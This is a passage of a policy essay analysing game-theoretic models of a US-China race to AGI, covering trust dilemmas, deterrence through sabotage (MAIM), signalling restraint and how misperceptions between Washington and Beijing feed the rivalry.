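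A rival that doubts the danger could easily look like the type that never stops. If Beijing carried on because it saw no danger, an anxious Washington might conclude that no evidence would make Beijing stop, when a single frightening accident might have been enough to change its mind.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. A state's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure. The paper's reasoning is that domination by a rival is an immediate risk, while misaligned AI is a prospective one. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so the risk of one cannot affect a state's choice. The formula also doesn't produce a dilemma if the multiple is below 1, because both states then gain security when both speed up equally, and racing leaves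 neither worse off than mutual restraint would.

Katzke and Futerman argue the opposite, that the race is a trust dilemma. They add a third risk to those of war and loss of control, which is that superintelligence would give a handful of people at home power over everyone else. They argue that because a race would be so dangerous, each state could hold back without being certain that the other would too, so verification would not have to be perfect.

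They concede that a state might still race. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would build superintelligence. By the same arithmetic, it should hold back if it thought China's chance was below 10 percent. Its decision depends at least as much on what it believes about China's intentions as on the technology.

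Their argument also assumes that both governments know what superintelligence could do. If China hadn't "woken up" to it, they say, America would have no reason to race.

Philip Root's models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) lie between the two positions. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. Adding superweapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

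Part of the dispute comes from different definitions of a pause. In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, nobody builds anything during a pause, so nobody loses, and the point at which the race becomes a trust dilemma doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. In Roussel and colleagues' model, somebody still wins during a pause, so a state with a high W has a reason to break it.

The difference matters most for a state that doubts the prize's value. Suppose such a state values winning at 1, losing at -0.4 and a disaster at -9. If a pause means that nobody builds, the state prefers a race to a mutual pause when it puts the chance of disaster below about 3 percent, because losing would hurt it little and a ban would remove its chance of winning. Doubt about the prize therefore favours a pause that lets safe development continue, as in case (b), much more reliably than it favours a ban.

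Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes at length, raises a sharper objection. He argues that a government convinced enough about AGI to take the danger seriously will also see that economic and military dominance is at stake. In the terms used here, W and C rise together. If China moved from W = 0.3 and C = 0.1 to W = 1 and C = 0.5, case (c), where restraint is possible, would become case (a), where a race is certain.

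Aschenbrenner's point holds more weakly for a government that is fully convinced than for one that is halfway convinced. W cannot go above 1 but C has no upper limit, so once a state thinks the winner takes everything, further alarm can only push it towards restraint, as in case (e). Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further, arguing that going fast isn't clearly good for a country even on selfish grounds.

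Neither "prisoner's dilemma" nor "trust dilemma" fits every pair of governments. With the beliefs in case (a), China would race whatever the United States did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, while the United States would hold back if it were sure China would too, as in a trust dilemma. When one government believes AGI is near and decisive and the other doubts it, it makes more sense to ask which of them would hold back if it were sure the other would, and then how sure it would need to be.

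### What the models leave out

In all these models, the rivals choose between going faster and going slower. A doubter could also put its money into using AI and let others push the frontier. Abraham and colleagues combine the gains from developing AGI with the gains from adopting it, although they note that America may be concentrating on development and China on adoption. They also leave out any advantage to the country that comes second, which may be the most serious gap for the rivalry between these two countries.

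Most of the models also assume that the race has an end. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a goal that ends it, which is why there is no GDP race. They think only a decisive strategic advantage could be such a goal. A government that doesn't expect one would not see itself as in a race, so assigning it W = 0.3 in a contest with a winner may misdescribe how it thinks. Roussel and colleagues admit that the loser might later build its own superintelligence, which would change both the incentives and the risk.

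The models also hold beliefs fixed, apart from what players learn about a rival's capability or conduct. No player comes to believe in AGI because a rival is spending heavily on it, or changes course after an accident. Signalling games let one side's actions change the other's beliefs, and real-options models such as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) let states choose when to move, but they raise separate questions about timing. Apart from Root's, the models in this group also rule out attacks and sabotage, and none lets one state pay the other to hold back.

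Nobody has measured W or C for any government, and small differences change the predicted outcome. In case (b), both states pause if China's W is 0.3, face a trust dilemma if it is 0.6, and race if it is 1. An analyst could not use Beijing's budgets or speeches to distinguish 0.3 from 0.6.

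## Why the more convinced side may race early or strike first

A government that believes AGI is near and decisive can't assume its rival will stay skeptical. Most race models omit this problem because they hold beliefs fixed. The believer may think its rival's doubt gives it a temporary lead and speed up before that lead ends, or attack if the rival starts to catch up. The doubter may also change its mind and attack the believer.

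### Speeding up while the rival doubts

The side that believes AGI is near and decisive has a reason to race before its rival does. While the doubting side puts its money and chips into factories and hospitals, each month of frontier AI work adds to the believer's lead. The believer doesn't expect this to last, since an accident, a startling new model or a change of leader could change the doubter's mind. It therefore speeds up now, while extra effort widens the lead most.

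The same reasoning applies to chip controls. They slow a rival most before it has built its own chip industry, so a believer would impose them before the doubter sees an urgent need to build one. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, such thinking spread in Washington under President Biden after ChatGPT's release. But the first broad chip controls came out in October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT, so the concern that followed its release can't explain them. Washington has also acted on the idea inconsistently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points to its repeated loosening of the controls.

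Hurrying can also change the doubter's mind. Suppose the believer needs five years to reach superintelligence at its normal pace and three in a crash programme. If the doubter has a 10 percent chance of changing its mind each year, the believer has a 59 percent chance of finishing unopposed at the normal pace. A crash programme improves those odds only if the doubter's yearly chance of changing its mind stays at or below 16 percent. If the yearly chance is already 30 percent, a crash programme is the better choice even if it raises that chance to almost 45 percent. The believer therefore has most reason to hurry when it thinks the doubter will soon change its mind anyway.

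Some believers also want a lead for safety reasons. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down for safety work at the most dangerous moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not start a preventive war in the meantime and that Washington would actually use its lead for safety. The second assumption looks weak under a president who has called the danger a hoax.

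### When waiting offers no protection

Real options theory treats an investment as a choice that a company can delay. If the investment is irreversible and might fail badly, waiting is usually valuable, because the company may learn more or watch a competitor make the mistake first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that waiting would not protect a country in a race to AGI, because a misaligned system would ruin the country that waited as well as the one that built it.

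In Tan's model, the first state to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the harm a catastrophe does to each state, I the leader's investment, and S the follower's share of the benefits. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following.

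Suppose AGI costs 10 to build, is worth 40, and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, but would do 200 in damage to each state if it went wrong.

| Follower's share of the benefits | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following |
|---|---|---|
| **None (S = 0)** | −18 | −40 |
| **40 percent (S = 0.4)** | −30.8 | −27.2 |

If the winner takes everything, a state would rather lead and expect to lose 18 than follow and expect to lose 40, although both states would be better off if nobody deployed. With these numbers, leading is better than following whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying it brings an expected gain only above 62.5. Tan calls the range in between, where states deploy at an expected loss, the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region, since doubling the damage to 400 raises the upper limit to 112.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

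This seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues' finding that a large enough danger can make restraint stable. Tan's explanation is that they model the choice before a race begins, while the suicide region describes a race already under way, in which each state assumes its rival will accelerate.

A doubter rejects the assumption that S is close to zero and expects to share in the benefits even if it comes second. If its share is 40 percent, which corresponds to a winner's advantage, W, of about a third, it would rather follow than lead. In this example, the suicide region disappears once the follower's share reaches about 44 percent.

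A believer facing a doubter should also question whether its rival would deploy first. If neither state deploys, neither suffers the catastrophe, and waiting is worth 0 instead of −40. With S at zero, the believer should deploy only if it thinks the doubter has more than a 45 percent chance of otherwise deploying first. The model therefore supports racing much more strongly against another believer than against a doubter, unless the doubter is likely to change its mind soon.

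Good monitoring could help the more convinced side wait. Tan finds that a leader can put safety first if it can verify that its rival is far from deploying. But near the end of a race, the laggard might see from the same monitoring that it is about to lose and deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

The pressure to race grows if a state thinks it would be more careful than its rival. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", which equals D times the difference between the two states' chances of building AGI safely. If the believer gives itself an 80 percent chance and its rival 70 percent, the premium is 20, twice the cost of the investment, so leading would beat following even if AGI were worth nothing. A believer that fears losing control could easily see the doubter as careless because the doubter doesn't share that fear.

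### Attacking before the rival catches up

A believer that is ahead may also consider force if its rival begins to close the gap. In *Superpowers and AGI*, a report featured in the Washington think tank CNAS's digest *Sharper* (2026), Jacob Stokes argues that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first, the United States should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on the data centres involved. He thinks robotics is one area where such a breakthrough could occur. But China would invest heavily in robots even if it cared only about its factories, so Washington might attack a country that wasn't racing for AGI.

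In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff in which the attack would come from the state that is behind. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from a covert cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre. Because every state knows this, none makes the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and think the leading powers are already in this position because frontier AI projects are so easy to damage.

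Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that rivals could disrupt a frontier AI project. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and rivals could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a rival acts before the project succeeds, so the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out.

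However, the threat of sabotage deters a state only if its rival seems to care enough about the project to carry it out. Suppose a superintelligence project costs 30 and would be worth 100 to the state that completes it. If the rival is certain to attempt sabotage and has an 80 percent chance of success, the project's expected value is only 20, so it isn't worth starting. If there is only a 25 percent chance that the rival takes superintelligence seriously enough to try, the expected value is 80 and the state goes ahead.

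Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* restates the case for MAIM as a series of claims. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. If the Chinese government doubted this, it would have no reason to threaten sabotage, and American developers would not need to fear it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security establishments will understand the stakes. Their job is to spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake, and Chinese analysts can be expected to be as alert as American ones. This is plausible for the analysts, but a deterrent threat also requires leaders prepared to carry it out. Chinese leaders who haven't decided whether AGI is near are unlikely to risk a war over it.

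A skeptical government whose spies have prepared for sabotage may be more dangerous than one that has done nothing, because it could move from indifference to attack very quickly. MAIM's advocates want states to escalate in steps, with warnings and small acts of sabotage before large ones. They also want states to agree in advance that handing AI research over entirely to AI would provoke a response. A government that became convinced only after its rival had taken that step would have missed the period for warnings. Experts disagree about how much time it would have left. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks fully automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect months to years.

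The more convinced side might also misjudge its rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't observe one another's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. Even good evidence may not prevent this mistake. The Modern War Institute recounts that some senior American officials refused to believe their nuclear monopoly had ended, even after aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test.

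Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so it would be an obvious target for a side that came late to the view that AGI is decisive. The NonZero Newsletter points out that China once had a reason to protect Taiwan's chip factories, because it also got their best chips. Export controls have weakened that reason. If America then pulled clearly ahead in a race that China had come to see as decisive, disabling the factories could become a Chinese goal in itself.

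### Whether superintelligence would be decisive

Katzke and Futerman pointed out that an AI lead over the United States or China would be decisive only if it could overcome that country's nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think it could, because a state with sole access to superhuman scientists could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone could respond. They argue that this speed matters more than any particular weapon.

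In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that even a state with a huge economic and military advantage from AGI could not rely on destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or stopping every missile. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. Even an attack that destroyed 99 percent of 600 warheads would leave the defender with six.

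Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also judge that a decisive advantage would require many demanding technical conditions. Rendall and colleagues are less willing to rule it out. They compare people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

Fearon's argument is strong because a defender can deter a more intelligent attacker even if only a few of its weapons would survive, and the attacker would have to be almost certain that none would. The argument is weaker against slower forms of domination, such as economic pressure or hacking that never justifies a nuclear response. It also depends on the defender being well prepared, and a government that doubts superintelligence has less reason to prepare for it.

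### Why fear could be enough

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Without concrete evidence of superintelligence, leaders are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. If both governments came to take superintelligence seriously, the first reason would no longer apply, but the nuclear risk would remain.

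Some argue that leaders might even risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were a rival's decisive advantage. They would be most tempted if they could see the rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

A government's beliefs about superintelligence could be dangerous even if they are wrong. If it feared losing its nuclear deterrent, it might disperse its missiles, shorten the time it allows for a decision or let a computer order a launch. Each step would protect against a disarming strike but make an accidental war more likely. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think a weaker state losing ground might find such a system attractive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state that thought its deterrent was about to fail might feel an "imperative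 to strike first".

Even if Fearon is right that no disarming attack would work, a war could still start if one government thought such an attack could work. The chance of such a war depends partly on what each government wrongly believes about the other.

### How a leader could show restraint

A state that is likely to gain an overwhelming lead could try to convince its rivals that it won't use the lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest analyse how the United States might do this. In their game, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

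Suppose a preventive war costs each side 20. Using the advantage gives an aggressive leader 50 and costs its rival 100, and leaving it unused gives both 0. The rival then prefers to attack if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the leader will use its advantage. The result depends on when the leader pays for its signal:

| Signal | When the leader pays | Can it reassure? |
|---|---|---|
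| **Tying hands**, such as a public promise | Only if it breaks the promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least 50 |
| **Sunk cost**, such as destroying equipment | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| **Instalment cost**, such as upkeep of a monitoring centre | Later, whatever it does | No |
| **Reducible cost**, such as a deposit | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | Yes, if the deposit is at least 50 |

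A sunk cost can't show that a leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader is more willing to bear it. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid a war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 70, because avoiding the war also lets it gain the 50. Large enough penalties and deposits change what an aggressive leader will do, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces.

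A country that dominated the world would have little to fear from a bad reputation, so the penalty for breaking an ordinary promise would probably be too small. Patell and Guest's most concrete idea for a deposit is to house many American AI chips in a country that Washington doesn't control. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. The United States might try to retake the chips by force, but it would then have to strike the host and its rival at the same time.

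A deposit that looks enormous today could also seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Even if a promise would bind the current president, the rival might expect a more aggressive successor to break it. With the numbers above, a more than 20 percent chance of this is enough to make the rival attack. Patell and Guest also suggest smaller steps, such as giving Congress more say over first strikes and training American models to respect other countries' sovereignty. They think several such measures together might reassure a rival even if no single one would.

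Reassurance is much easier when the rival has doubts. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that America will get one if so, and a 50 percent chance that America would then use it. The chance of all three is 12.5 percent, which is too low to give the rival a reason to attack, even without a reassuring signal from America. If the rival became certain that the advantage is possible and that America will get it, the chance would rise to 50 percent. America would suddenly need to send a very strong signal, such as a large deposit, which would take time to negotiate.

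The leader therefore has reason to arrange its guarantees while the other side is still unconvinced. But a rival that hadn't worried about American superintelligence might start to worry if Washington promised not to misuse it. Patell and Guest acknowledge a similar risk, that new rules for AI-derived weapons could suggest such weapons are on the way, though they think the benefits probably outweigh it.

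### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, 2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose an alternative to racing that doesn't depend on anyone's promises. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy's priority is to avoid a strategic disaster however AGI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It is inspired by developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry.

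Investing in resilience suits a government that can't tell whether its rival thinks AGI is near and decisive, or whether the rival is about to change its mind. If the rival suddenly became convinced and attacked, it would do less damage, and expecting this might deter it. Washington would also have less reason to strike first or deploy an unsafe system out of fear, because falling behind for a while would be less dangerous. If AGI turned out to be distant or less decisive than expected, much of the spending would still help against ordinary cyberattacks.

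But resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, and would treat a state as belligerent if it did so while refusing transparency and talks. If Beijing came to share that view, it might see the hardening of American data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance and attack before the work was finished. If Beijing doubted that AGI was near and decisive, it would be more likely to see ordinary security, so the safest time to build such defences is before the rival becomes convinced.

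Rideout also does much less to reduce the danger of losing control. Backup data centres and better missile defences could help a country survive an attack or a period of falling behind, but they wouldn't stop its own laboratories from building a system that nobody could control.

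## How each side's mistakes about the other feed the race

A government that misjudges its rival can provoke a race nobody wanted or miss one that has already started. Robert Jervis described both dangers in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, and they call for opposite remedies.

In Robert Jervis's **spiral model**, the danger is too much alarm. Two states want only to be safe, and each arms in case the other attacks. Each knows its own weapons are defensive and assumes the other knows this too, so when the other arms in reply, it looks hostile rather than frightened, and the first state arms again. Threats make such a rivalry worse, while reassurance can calm it.

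In the **deterrence model**, the danger is too little alarm. One state wants to gain at the other's expense and is looking for signs of weakness. It takes concessions as a sign that nobody will resist, so it demands more, as Hitler did after the Munich agreement. In this situation, reassurance makes war more likely and firmness can prevent it.

Jervis noticed that disagreements about which model fitted the Cold War were mostly disagreements about what the Soviet Union wanted. The right model for the AI rivalry likewise depends on what each government wants and believes, which is hard for outsiders to establish.

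### Two mistakes Washington could make

Suppose Beijing doubts that AGI is near and decisive, but Washington thinks Beijing believes it is. Washington speeds up and tightens its restrictions to stay ahead of a rival that isn't racing, and Beijing sees a hostile power trying to keep it down. The spiral model describes this kind of mistake, and in case (d) of the worked model the mistake created a 12 percent risk of catastrophe that neither government wanted.

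If Beijing is a believer but Washington mistakes it for a doubter, Washington might sell Beijing advanced chips, leave American laboratories poorly guarded and assume it has years to react. Beijing might conclude it could push for AGI without provoking a response. In the same model, with W at 1 and C at 0.5 for both states, an American pause based on this mistake raises the chance that America loses the race from 38 to 56 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 15 to 8 percent because only one state is cutting corners.

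Too much alarm therefore mainly raises the risk of catastrophe, while too little mainly raises the risk of defeat. With these numbers, too little alarm is roughly three times as harmful to Washington as too much. If Washington considered only its own interests, it would race whenever it thought there was more than about a one-in-four chance that Beijing was a believer. China would bear most of the harm from a false alarm.

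Beijing may also misjudge Washington by doubting that Americans mean what they say. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) describes explaining Dario Amodei's views to a Chinese acquaintance who has worked around AI for years. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, thinks that AI may multiply national power and that democracies should therefore dominate it. The acquaintance was baffled that there was nothing more to his position. Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing search balance sheets and polls for signs of a coordinated plot against China, and often miss the real convictions and disagreements behind American policy.

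Such analysts would be partly right, since President Trump's statements fit a wish for American leadership better than a belief in superintelligence. But if they treated every American claim about AGI as a sales pitch, they would underestimate how far a convinced government might go to stop a rival. They would also dismiss warnings about losing control of AI, even if the warnings were correct.

### From American talk to Chinese effort

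Critics of the race fear a spiral in which American talk of a decisive race leads Washington to restrict chips. Beijing takes the restrictions as containment or as a sign that AGI matters, so China works harder, and Americans see their fears confirmed. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma and so making a needless conflict more likely.

In July 2026, Trump said of the AI race that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win. Period" (Seth, 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). In his September essay calling for slower development, Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He argued that such a lead could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

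This talk is more loosely connected to chip controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are really about advanced AI rather than semiconductors. In January 2025, TIME reported that OpenAI's o3 model had led many people in Washington to expect AGI sooner. The analyst Greg Allen, who supported the Biden administration's new chip rules, said it mattered a lot that America "gets there before China". But the controls began in 2022 with a broader worry. That autumn, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, listed AI alongside microelectronics and quantum information systems, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

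Rhetoric and export controls can also move in opposite directions. In December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, while still describing AI as a race that settles everything. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the decision, arguing that the critics' case depended on superintelligence being close. Its claim that AI progress had plateaued has since proved wrong, which weakens its defence of the sales but not its point that the choice depends on how close superintelligence is.

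Beijing took Amodei's essay as hostile. Amodei wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. The foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and vicious competition (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

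Reading the essay as containment was partly right, because Amodei does want to keep China behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the same article, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the computing power that frontier AI needs. Chinese officials did acknowledge some danger, and the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on managing AI security risks. But none of the official replies treated the essay as news that AGI was close.

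Chinese coverage of American forecasts sometimes did the reverse, keeping the timeline and dropping the rivalry. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes an American and a Chinese company racing towards superintelligence. Sina Finance and The Paper, two large Chinese outlets, ran an article that put AGI in July 2027 but removed every mention of China from the timeline. A Chinese video of an interview with two of the forecasters stopped before the discussion of racing China. Audiences could learn that AGI might be near without learning that Americans expected to race China for it.

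Discussion was franker on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the scenario had more than 155,000 views. Some users took the forecast seriously. Others called it half science fiction, complained of bias against China or suspected an attempt to influence American policy. The scenario describes a coup against the Communist Party, yet its website remained accessible in China. This might mean that officials saw no reason to control talk of AGI, or only that few people were reading the scenario.

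*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report, has drawn two different responses. Guancha's *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), drawing on a Guardian article, treats the report as a sign of growing hostility in American AI and notes that the US-China commission proposed a Manhattan Project a few months after Aschenbrenner did. The columnist 余 accepts Aschenbrenner's forecast that AGI will probably arrive by 2030, but sees chip controls and the contest over data centres as early signs of an arms race and wants an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. This is one investor's opinion, but it shows that a Chinese reader can learn from American writing that AGI matters without concluding that China should race.

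China has worked harder in response to the chip controls. The controls set off a cycle of retaliation in which China restricted American access to critical minerals and rare earths, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Phenomenal World (2025) judged that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But there appears to be no public evidence that Beijing enlarged an AGI programme because Americans said AGI was near.

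The closest case is that of a single researcher, Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who wrote in a personal blog post in September 2026 that AI would probably match his own specialised programming within a year. He kept working on it because other companies would build such systems anyway. He also wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. That fear drove the American bomb project, although Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Liu's argument is the usual American one for racing, with the countries reversed. Zhang found that Chinese technologists online overwhelmingly supported Liu, and that anger at American Cold War talk was making many of them more radical.

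American officials and companies do treat Chinese progress as a reason to press harder. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said the Biden administration had not acted decisively enough to extend America's lead, and called access to chips the most important factor that Washington could control. In September 2026, the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models. Such copying would help a company whether it wanted to build AGI or make customer service cheaper. The last step of the spiral requires American officials to cite China's response to the controls as proof that China was racing for AGI all along, and examples of that are harder to find.

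The American public is more worried about China's position in AI than the U.S. government is. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, published in July 2026, reports a survey of 3,488 adults. Thirty-six percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States was, 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. Trump and Bessent both say America leads.

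Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43 percent to 30 percent), but less likely to consider American leadership extremely or very important (34 percent to 54 percent). These party figures don't fit the idea that people who think China is ahead are the keenest to win. The survey questions were about AI in general, so they don't show how many Americans think China is racing for AGI.

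### How much of the spiral has happened

A spiral over chips, minerals and trust is already visible. Each government has restricted something the other needs, and each calls its own restrictions defensive. A spiral over AGI is still mostly a prediction, because there is little evidence that American beliefs about AGI lead to similar beliefs in China.

The visible spiral doesn't explain everything China has done. In 2017, five years before the first broad chip controls, Beijing set its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. When Washington loosened its limits on H200 exports, Beijing responded by limiting imports. In a simple spiral, Washington's concession should have calmed Beijing. If Beijing was guarding against another cut-off, its distrust had continued even after Washington relaxed the policy that caused it.

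Chinese suspicion may have slowed the spread of belief in AGI. An official who thinks Amodei is protecting Anthropic's profits has little reason to infer from his warnings that AGI is near. But it also makes the wider rivalry worse, because the official sees a safety proposal as one more attempt to hold China back.

### Who gains from the mistake

Some American companies benefit if Washington thinks China is racing for AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI has opposed rules on using copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt America in the race. According to Guancha, Anthropic has spent millions of dollars lobbying for more regulation and safety measures, but says it will strongly oppose any policy it thinks would help China overtake the United States. Tighter chip controls would also hold back Chinese companies that sell competing models cheaply.

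Data centre builders can use the same fear. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026), an opinion piece, accuses the government and big technology companies of using China to sell the construction boom to a sceptical public. Bessent's September warning fits the accusation because he was answering a question about local opposition to data centres, though he has said much the same elsewhere.

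Nvidia's interests are different because it earns money by selling chips. It therefore attacked the Biden administration's export rules, and its chief executive supports the use of Chinese models. So the industry does not share an interest in making China look like a determined rival, and Washington hears from companies on both sides.

US officials have reasons to overstate China's pursuit of AGI. An agency that reports a Chinese AGI project can ask for money to respond, and it will probably be blamed less for overestimating China than for missing a real project. The US-China commission's proposed Manhattan Project for AGI would have benefited both AI companies and the officials who ran it, but that doesn't show that any commissioner exaggerated the danger.

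Chinese officials and companies have similar incentives. A ministry could cite American ambitions to defend its research budget, and Chinese chipmakers gain when Beijing treats dependence on American chips as a danger. But there seems to be no public record of Chinese officials citing an American race to AGI for these purposes. Chinese diplomats benefit most clearly, because they can present American safety proposals as selfish and Chinese ones as open to everyone. In June 2026, for example, the foreign ministry said AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026).

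Chinese commentators are quick to point out American interests. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) makes the accusation in its title. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, describes the whole American debate as a contest over who gets to define danger and write the rules. They may be right about these interests but still misjudge what Americans believe. Amodei could gain from chip controls and also sincerely think that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and he would write much the same essay whether or not he believed it.

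### Why a demonstration could change minds faster than talk

Talk about AGI is weak evidence that it is near, because people have many reasons to talk about it. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AGI is near. If there is a 90 percent chance that American executives would announce its approach when it was near, and an 80 percent chance that they would when it wasn't, hearing them do so should raise the official's estimate only to 22 percent. Now suppose an AI system carries out months of AI research by itself, which has a 60 percent chance of happening if AGI is near and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. Seeing this should raise the estimate from 20 percent to 75 percent. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why a government could ignore years of speeches and then change its mind within a week of seeing such a system.

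Matt Sheehan observes that China's leaders judge evidence without assuming that AGI is coming, which suggests that they would respond in roughly this way. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 frightened many Americans, while people in China were sceptical, according to Zhang. By contrast, the July attack on Hugging Face prompted a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website that month about losing control of AI. The attack demonstrated a danger, though, rather than a decisive advantage.

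Demonstrations also change American minds. DeepSeek's results in early 2025 suggested that a company could build a frontier model without the most advanced chips. Programmable Mutter's *America's plan to control global AI* took this as a sign that America's control over chips might be less decisive than Washington hoped. A supporter of chip controls could take the same result as a reason to tighten them, so people who agree about what a rival can do may still disagree about how to respond.

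Xi Jinping gave his most substantive speech on AI at a conference held days after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*. The release can't explain the speech's timing, because the foreign ministry had already publicised the conference in early June.

An American laboratory that wanted to convince Beijing that AI could escape control would need an impressive system to prove it, and that system would probably also convince Beijing that AI was worth having. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) warns that a large American lead could make China think its chance to act was running out. It cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. A demonstration meant to correct Beijing's lack of alarm could therefore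 alarm it too much.

### Racing against a rival that may not be racing

The usual case for racing assumes that the rival is racing too, or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this assumption in one of their main objections. In 2025, they pointed out that governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were free to download, all of which they thought would be unlikely in a real race. If China isn't racing, an American race could make it feel threatened enough to start.

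After allowing for the dangers of racing and for doubts about a decisive advantage, they give each side a payoff of 3 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, America does better by holding back only if its restraint makes China less likely to race. If America's choice had no effect on China's, racing would never be worse for America, because it would get 3 either way if China held back and 1 instead of 0 if China raced.

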